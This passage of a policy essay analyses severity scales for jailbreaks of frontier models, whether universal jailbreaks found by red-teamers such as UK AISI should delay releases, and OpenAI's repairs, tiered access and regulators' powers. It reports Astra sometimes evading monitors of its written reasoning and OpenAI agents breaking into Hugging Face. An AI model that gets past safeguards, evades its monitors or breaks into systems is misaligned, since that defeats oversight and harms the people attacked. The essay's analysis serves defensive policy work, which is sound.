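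On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding has a capability gain of 0, because every other model tested could do the same. That makes it CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. It would probably score points on all of those, because it worked on several flaws, it used an ordinary request, and the researchers found it within three days of the release.

If Sacks was right and the technique gave access to the unrestricted model's abilities, capability gain could be as high as 4, and the total score could fall in one of the upper levels. The disagreement between the company and the government is therefore entirely about the capability gain score, which existing public evidence doesn't settle. With the CJS scale, both sides could at least have seen which test to run.

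Universal jailbreaks can also receive different ratings. Anthropic rates its example of a public prompt that works across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. A jailbreak that works equally well but is known only to government specialists would score 0 for discoverability, giving it a lower total. Reviewers could still raise its level if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

The next table applies the Forum's axes to four cases. The scores are illustrative, and reasonable reviewers might choose different intermediate values.

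| Case | Capability gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon finding, if other tools do the same | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Outside the scale's purpose |
| Amazon finding, if it unlocked the unrestricted model's abilities | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Universal jailbreak found by specialists with privileged access | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| The same universal jailbreak after someone publishes it | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

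The third row resembles UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, where the testers had privileged access and some of their jailbreaks did not appear to weaken the model. In this example, publication adds three points even though the model and the technique stay the same. Reviewers can therefore keep a rating current only if they know who has the method, and a developer often can't know that.

The Forum's top score for scope also requires much less than the tests of universality do. A jailbreak needs to work on only two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It could therefore get the top score and still not count as universal in Anthropic's bug bounties or on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

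Neither industry scale has a separate axis for how long a jailbreak keeps working within a task. CNAS proposes one, called depth, which distinguishes single exchanges, longer conversations and long agentic tasks. Its other three axes are universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how many people can obtain it. Depth matters for long cyberattacks, but a reviewer using the industry scales would have to include it in the capability gain score, where readers couldn't see it separately.

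### Measuring against tools that already exist

Both scales measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available when reviewers score it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that led to the same behaviour would score 0.

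Rating severity against a moving baseline is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. An engineer with ten new reports should start with the jailbreaks that give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Against a baseline fixed in 2021, nearly every successful cyber jailbreak of a 2026 model might look severe, so the ratings wouldn't help the engineer choose. A moving baseline also protects useful work. If many models can already find a flaw, blocking one model from finding it hinders the people who would repair it and barely slows an attacker.

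A jailbreak's score can fall without any improvement to the safeguards, so a developer's record may improve even if it is slow to fix its model. UK AISI estimated that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, a jailbreak that unlocks something unique in July could score 0 within a year without being fixed.

The baseline also depends on the least careful developer. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that an attacker whom one model refuses "can simply move to the next one". If a weakly protected model counts as an available tool, every jailbreak of an equally capable but better-protected model has a low capability gain. Once a second weakly protected model exists, the first one's developer can claim the same about jailbreaks of its own model.

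Suppose five models can all do the same dangerous task and each has an easy jailbreak. Each jailbreak scores 0 when assessed alone, because the other four models offer the same help. These scores are correct in that fixing one model would achieve little, but they don't reflect the value of fixing all five, which would deny attackers the capability.

Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models with the same wording, which makes this problem more than hypothetical. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI, uses a scale that treats such a jailbreak as worse. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score out of 10 is:

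10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of tested companies, models and subject areas on which the method works. Fidelity is the average quality of its outputs. In 0DIN's example, a method works on models from three of five companies, seven of ten models overall and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, and scores 6.95. If it worked on every company's models, the score would rise to 8.4. On the industry scales, the same spread could reduce the capability gain to 0 if reviewers counted the other jailbroken models as available tools.

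0DIN's formula avoids the problem of the five models, but it doesn't measure whether the answers give an attacker anything a search engine wouldn't. A harmless trick that works everywhere could therefore get a high score. 0DIN's scale rates how widely a technique defeats safeguards, while Anthropic's and the Forum's rate how much danger a particular breach adds.

A partial solution would be to compare a jailbreak only with what other tools can do without one. Anthropic's defence in June meets this stricter test, because the company said that other models found the flaws without any bypass. Its written scale compares the jailbreak with scanners, public attack software and "comparable publicly deployed resources", but doesn't specify whether those resources can be jailbroken too.

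Reviewers could also publish two figures for capability gain. One would compare the jailbroken model with the tools available on a stated date, to help a developer decide what to fix today. The other would compare it with the same model without safeguards, to show how badly the safeguards had failed. This second figure wouldn't fall when a competitor released a stronger model. The Forum already uses both comparisons but combines them in one axis.

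The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025) called the choice of baseline an "open question" that might benefit from harmonised practice across the industry. The 2026 framework would harmonise practice by making the moving baseline standard, but agreement among developers wouldn't remove the effects of that choice.

### Who assigns the score

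Developers have the best information for rating a jailbreak of their own model, because they can run the version without safeguards, read the server records and repeat the attack. But they also have the most to lose from a high score. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will face the same doubts as the scores software vendors give to flaws in their own products.

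A developer's judgement has the most influence on the capability gain score, because a 0 can settle the case before reviewers consider anything else. The developer chooses which other models to test, how hard to push them and whether a slower or less reliable result counts as equivalent. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level doesn't limit these choices, since it applies only after reviewers have chosen the scores. For the Amazon finding, Anthropic had published the names of the models it compared, so the few outsiders who had the report could repeat the work.

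CNAS proposes that the US government do the assessment. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and then rate the risk. Depending on the rating, the response could range from a patch to identity checks or the withdrawal of public access. In June, this process would have provided the missing comparison, and the testers would have had no product to protect. But the government was also a party to that dispute, and it ordered the suspension before anyone had published a technical assessment. An official rating would be more credible if the agencies had to explain it before acting, except in an emergency.

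Resilient Cyber prefers moving the scale to an industry standards group, and suggests the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) project run by OWASP, a software-security organisation. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The move would add government agencies, banks and researchers to the discussion, but the developers would still be part of it.

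The history of CVSS also suggests that a good scale can cause trouble when people use it for the wrong decision. For years, US agencies set deadlines for fixing software flaws largely by CVSS score. Resilient Cyber cites research that found this worked no better than choosing flaws at random, because the score doesn't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those rules with a decision process that considers such circumstances.

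The jailbreak scales have a similar gap. They rate how easily someone could find and use a technique, but not whether anyone is using it. Anthropic is in a good position to check, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The scales also leave out which systems the model can access. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot, and only the organisation that deployed the model may know which it is.

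## Should a universal jailbreak stop a release?

A severity rating helps a developer decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but not whether to release the model. OpenAI faced that decision twice in 2026, after UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times, OpenAI updated the safeguards and released the model. Neither model's system card reports that UK AISI confirmed that the updates fixed the jailbreaks.

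OpenAI could instead have held each model back until the repair passed a retest. A developer could also judge only how much risk the release adds to what attackers can already do, or release in tiers and keep the most dangerous abilities for vetted users.

### Holding the model until a repair passes a retest

OpenAI's framework makes adequate safeguards a condition for releasing a model at its High level. If experts get past the safeguards in a few hours, the developer loses much of its evidence that it meets the condition. The safeguards might still be adequate, because monitoring or bans could prevent the harm, but the developer should have to show that before the release. The main reason to set a condition in advance is that a launch date and competing products can make a partial repair look sufficient, so the condition helps very little if the developer relaxes it under that pressure.

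Delaying a release also risks less than going ahead. A delay of a week or two loses the developer revenue and holds up some of its customers' work, while a successful attack on a bank or a power grid could do far more damage, which nobody could undo. UK AISI needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, so a second attempt on the repaired version might have taken a few days.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as passing a jailbreak test. A rule that requires no universal jailbreaks would stop every release, since UK AISI has found one in every system whose safeguards it tested, and OpenAI thinks any model probably has some. The rule would also give developers a reason to hire weaker testers or stop them early, so that they find no jailbreak.

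A retest of fixed length avoids both problems. Suppose experts need six hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. If a repair changed nothing, the same team would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding none in 40 hours, so finding none would be good evidence that the repair helped. But it would rule out only rates above about one jailbreak per 13 hours, so the developer could claim that the repair had little more than doubled the average time needed. To show a tenfold improvement, the team would have to work for about 180 hours without success, which is roughly a month for one expert. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume a constant rate of discovery.

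### Repairing, monitoring and releasing

If every model has universal jailbreaks, waiting for a test that finds none only postpones the release. A developer can do more good by making jailbreaks hard to find and removing them quickly. Anthropic says it wants to be the first, with its safety partners, to find major jailbreaks, so that it can fix them before malicious actors use them. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a series of successful steps, and that its safeguards can still stop an attacker who completes one of them.

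Delaying a release could also deprive defenders of the model when it would help them most. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and the company thinks this advantage may shrink as offensive abilities improve. How much defenders benefit depends on how quickly organisations install the resulting patches, which OpenAI doesn't control.

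The main objection is that a repair may block one prompt and leave the underlying weakness in place. Suppose a classifier fails to recognise a whole type of disguised request. If the developer trains it on one reported example, it may catch that example and similar ones, but an attacker who understands why the disguise worked can create a new one. UK AISI's repeated success against Sol fits this pattern.

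A simple calculation shows how much such a repair is worth. Suppose an attacker needs F working hours to find a new universal jailbreak after each repair, and the developer needs R working hours to notice it and fix it. If the attacker always starts again at once, the share of the time in which they have a working jailbreak is:

R / (R + F)

Anthropic took roughly two weeks, or about 80 working hours, to train the new classifier for Fable 5. The table compares that with a one-day repair.

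| Time to find a new jailbreak | Repair takes two weeks | Repair takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 93% | 57% |
| 60 hours | 57% | 12% |

An expert who needs only six hours to find a jailbreak would have a working one almost all the time if the developer repaired them every two weeks. Making jailbreaks take ten times longer to find has the same effect as repairing them ten times faster, and the developer would need to do both to lock this attacker out most of the time. Most attackers are less skilled than UK AISI's experts, so they would have access less often. But the calculation leaves out jailbreaks that attackers share, and R grows if the developer is slow to notice a new jailbreak.

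People who favor repairing the safeguards and then releasing the model object to waiting until the safeguards are perfect. They could still accept a retest, which only checks whether a particular repair works. Without one, the developer doesn't know whether the repair has raised F at all.

### Judging only the added risk

Withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it deprives everyone else of the model. On this view, a universal jailbreak matters only to the extent that the jailbroken model helps attackers more than the tools they already have. Anthropic used this argument to defend Fable 5 in June, when it showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

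The argument is weakest for the most capable models, which have no equivalent elsewhere. OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6 models could write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra succeeded in 31.5% of cases, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol in at most 5.5%, and GPT-6 Luna in none. On this test, a jailbreak of Luna would give an attacker nothing, while an equally effective jailbreak of Astra could give them an ability that OpenAI's other models mostly lack. A developer that judges by added risk could therefore justify releasing Luna with a known jailbreak while holding Astra back.

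It also implies that the risk from a given release shrinks with time. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If the gap stays that small, a closed model's safeguards mainly need to hold for about half a year. A developer could also wait half a year and then release the model without fixing the jailbreak, because open-weight models would have caught up.

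Judging a release by the risk it adds favors developers that reach a new level of capability later. The first developer has to answer for the whole increase in risk, while its rivals can argue that its model already makes the capability available. That argument fails if the first model is well protected, because a rival with weak safeguards then still adds a lot of risk. The added-risk standard therefore supports not recalling a model over a trivial finding, but it gives little support for releasing a leading model with a universal jailbreak.

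### Releasing in tiers

An identity check and a review of a person's employer can help establish whether they have permission to attack a target, which a classifier can't detect. With tiered access, security professionals can use the full model while the public gets a version with stricter safeguards. The developer can make those safeguards stricter than it otherwise would, because people with a legitimate need have another way to get help.

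Outside advisers on GPT-5.5 recommended a similar division, according to OpenAI. They wanted many kinds of authorised research to remain available to everyone, as long as it was limited to users' own systems, open-source code or laboratory environments and produced only defensive results. They thought some more advanced work might be too sensitive for the public but was important for verified defenders.

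How well access tiers protect against jailbreaks depends on whether they restrict who can use the model or only which safeguards each user faces. If only a few vetted partners can use the model, a jailbreak is of little use to anyone else. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, with different safeguards for different users, and OpenAI gives vetted defenders more permissive safeguards on Astra. In both cases, the model that the public uses still has the dangerous abilities. A universal jailbreak of the public version could give an attacker much of what a vetted user gets, or even more, since vetted users still face some restrictions. Tiers of this kind therefore reduce the burden of strict safeguards on defenders without making those safeguards harder to break.

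Vetting has its own weaknesses. An attacker could steal a vetted user's account, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security and returns them to standard access if they don't. The company says it is also restricting access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk jurisdictions. Researchers without a large employer may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. OpenAI sets the criteria for access and can remove people, although its account of GPT-5.5 says the programme avoids making the company "centrally decide who is allowed to defend themselves".

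### What OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found that GPT-5.5's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, although UK AISI was unable to verify the final version.

OpenAI offers other evidence for that finding. It ran separate campaigns with outside red-teamers, some of them on longer tasks, and reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. For UK AISI's jailbreak, it mentions only the updates and doesn't claim that the launch version blocked it. The campaigns also show only that the launch version stopped attacks OpenAI already knew about. Since the original attack had taken six hours, OpenAI could probably have supplied a corrected version and waited for a retest without much delay. The release is therefore hard to defend, even if one accepts that no safeguards are perfect.

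OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government, which asked for this limited start. The preview began on 26 June, and the general release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. In the system card published that day, OpenAI promises further testing with UK AISI but doesn't report a retest of the repairs.

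OpenAI took more precautions with Astra, its first model at the Critical level, delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It attributes the delay to Astra's cyber capabilities and to lessons from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It doesn't mention an outside tester's jailbreak as a reason.

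At launch, OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The system card compares how many tasks each model completes with standard access and with Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
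| Writing code that proves a flaw is exploitable | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for authorised testing | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Daybreak Blue also raises both models' completion rate for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities to 100%. Even with this access, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, so vetted users don't get everything the model can do. The low figures for standard access show that the safeguards restrict ordinary requests, but don't measure what an attacker could obtain with a jailbreak.

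OpenAI also tested its repairs more broadly than it had reported for earlier models. Cyber jailbreaks from previous rounds no longer produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known flaws into working attacks. Systematic variations on established attacks produced none either, which is some evidence that the repairs work against more than the original prompts. But a search for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it is still testing the mitigations it added in response.

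Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks with its trained refusals as the only safeguard, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra's score probably isn't just due to memorising known attacks.

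Four private organisations with a partial view of the safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to elicit behaviour that OpenAI's policies are supposed to block, and OpenAI also checked how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserved. The card doesn't give the number of lesser jailbreaks the organisations found or the time they spent. Its section on jailbreak red-teaming doesn't include a test by UK AISI, which had broken the safeguards on both earlier models.

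| Model | Outside testers' result | Repair | Outside confirmation of the repair | Access at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours | Several updates | None, because of a configuration problem | General, with more permissive access for vetted defenders |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round | Mitigations for the specific jailbreaks reported | None reported | Trusted partners for 13 days, then general |
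| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria | Mitigations for jailbreaks OpenAI found itself | None reported | Broad, with advanced cyber work limited to selected testers at first |

OpenAI took stricter precautions with each of these three releases, but it published no outside confirmation that a repair had worked in any of them. This gap matters most for Astra because the model is so capable. The most useful missing test would be for UK AISI's team to attack Astra's launch version for a fixed number of hours, with the same view of the safeguards it had for Sol.

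### Facts that should change the decision

A jailbreak that is tolerable in one model can be a good reason to delay the release of another. OpenAI's cyber threat model for GPT-5.6 concentrates on three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. OpenAI says the groups likely to attempt these attacks lack the necessary skills, money or equipment, and that GPT-5.6 doesn't necessarily remove those obstacles. In OpenAI's tests, Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself, so someone who jailbroke it would still have needed considerable skill and resources.

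That reasoning doesn't apply to Astra, and the case for holding back the model is much stronger, even if its safeguards are harder to break. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. If a universal jailbreak preserved this ability, Astra could provide much of the skill that Sol's users would have had to supply themselves.

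Capability tests before a release may also understate what the model can do later. UK AISI found that measured capability changes when testers let an AI agent use more computing power. A decision to tolerate a jailbreak because the model is too weak to be dangerous should therefore lapse if later tests show dangerous capabilities.

Breadth matters most when a jailbreak covers every step of a serious attack. A jailbreak that gets a model to help find a flaw, exploit it and move through the victim's network is more dangerous than one that gets it to answer a longer list of unrelated questions. UK AISI's jailbreaks of Sol supported long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, so they were broad in the way that matters for cyberattacks.

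Before delaying a release, a developer has to reproduce the jailbreak on the complete system it intends to release. OpenAI runs some of its jailbreak tests on the model alone, and a jailbreak that works there may fail once classifiers are switched on. Repairs should also be tested on the complete system. If testers can't get the launch configuration, as happened with GPT-5.5, the developer has no independent evidence about the version that people will use. A jailbreak that testers developed with inside information still counts, because other people may be able to use it without that information once someone has written it down.

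If monitors can detect a jailbreak in use, the developer has a better case for releasing the model, at least where the harm takes weeks to prepare. Suppose a laboratory project needs four weeks of help from the model, and the developer detects the jailbreak after three days and takes two more weeks to block it. The attacker loses access a little over halfway through the project and has to find another jailbreak.

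Detection is harder when the developer can't see who is using the model. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business. Without the identifier, OpenAI is less likely to be able to link suspicious requests to the person who sent them. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its written reasoning, mostly in tests where OpenAI told it to. A hostile user who had already jailbroken the model could presumably give it the same instruction. Evading those monitors would not necessarily hide the attack, because OpenAI's misuse classifiers also examine requests, answers and the model's internal activity.

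Once a model's weights are openly released, the developer can no longer repair its safeguards, monitor its use or restrict access by tier. Users can also remove the safeguards altogether, which makes a universal jailbreak irrelevant. The developer therefore has to decide whether the release would be acceptable with no lasting safeguards.

### What governments can require

The export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June suited the problem poorly, because they were aimed at foreign users but also cut off American ones. The government's actions in this period also didn't match how serious the known jailbreaks were. It suspended Fable 5 over a finding that Anthropic called narrow, but GPT-5.6 Sol was generally released nine days after those controls ended, even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for it.

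The government asked OpenAI for a limited preview of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed. Fable 5 was still offline when the preview began, so OpenAI had a recent example of what might happen if it refused. In those circumstances, the government can influence a release by making a request, even without formal power to approve it.

President Trump issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, ten days before the directive against Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the order sets up a clearinghouse through which government agencies deal with cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic worked with the government while officials developed the approach behind the order, and later made several commitments of its own, including early access for government testers.

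Anthropic's promise of early access sets no fixed review period and doesn't give officials a veto. The company wants to develop a common standard with government and industry, which it describes as voluntary, but it also calls for binding regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It promises that when it builds new safeguards in response to a significant jailbreak, it will share them with the government for independent testing. This would help with the problem of unverified repairs, but Anthropic doesn't promise to keep the model offline until the testing is finished.

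The UK also relies on developers' cooperation. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a developer can release a model after the institute has broken its safeguards. OpenAI says the institute's testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards is ongoing and isn't tied to individual launches. Continuous testing suits safeguards that change often, but it provides no fixed point at which a bad result would delay a release.

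The European Union has clearer legal powers. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set the start date for these enforcement powers at 2 August 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol's release but before Astra's.

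The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before release, and it sets no standard for universal jailbreaks. The Commission could order a withdrawal over one only if it judged this necessary and appropriate. It would need much the same evidence as a developer deciding whether to hold back the model: what the jailbreak unlocks, whether it works on the released version, and whether a fix has survived an independent attack.
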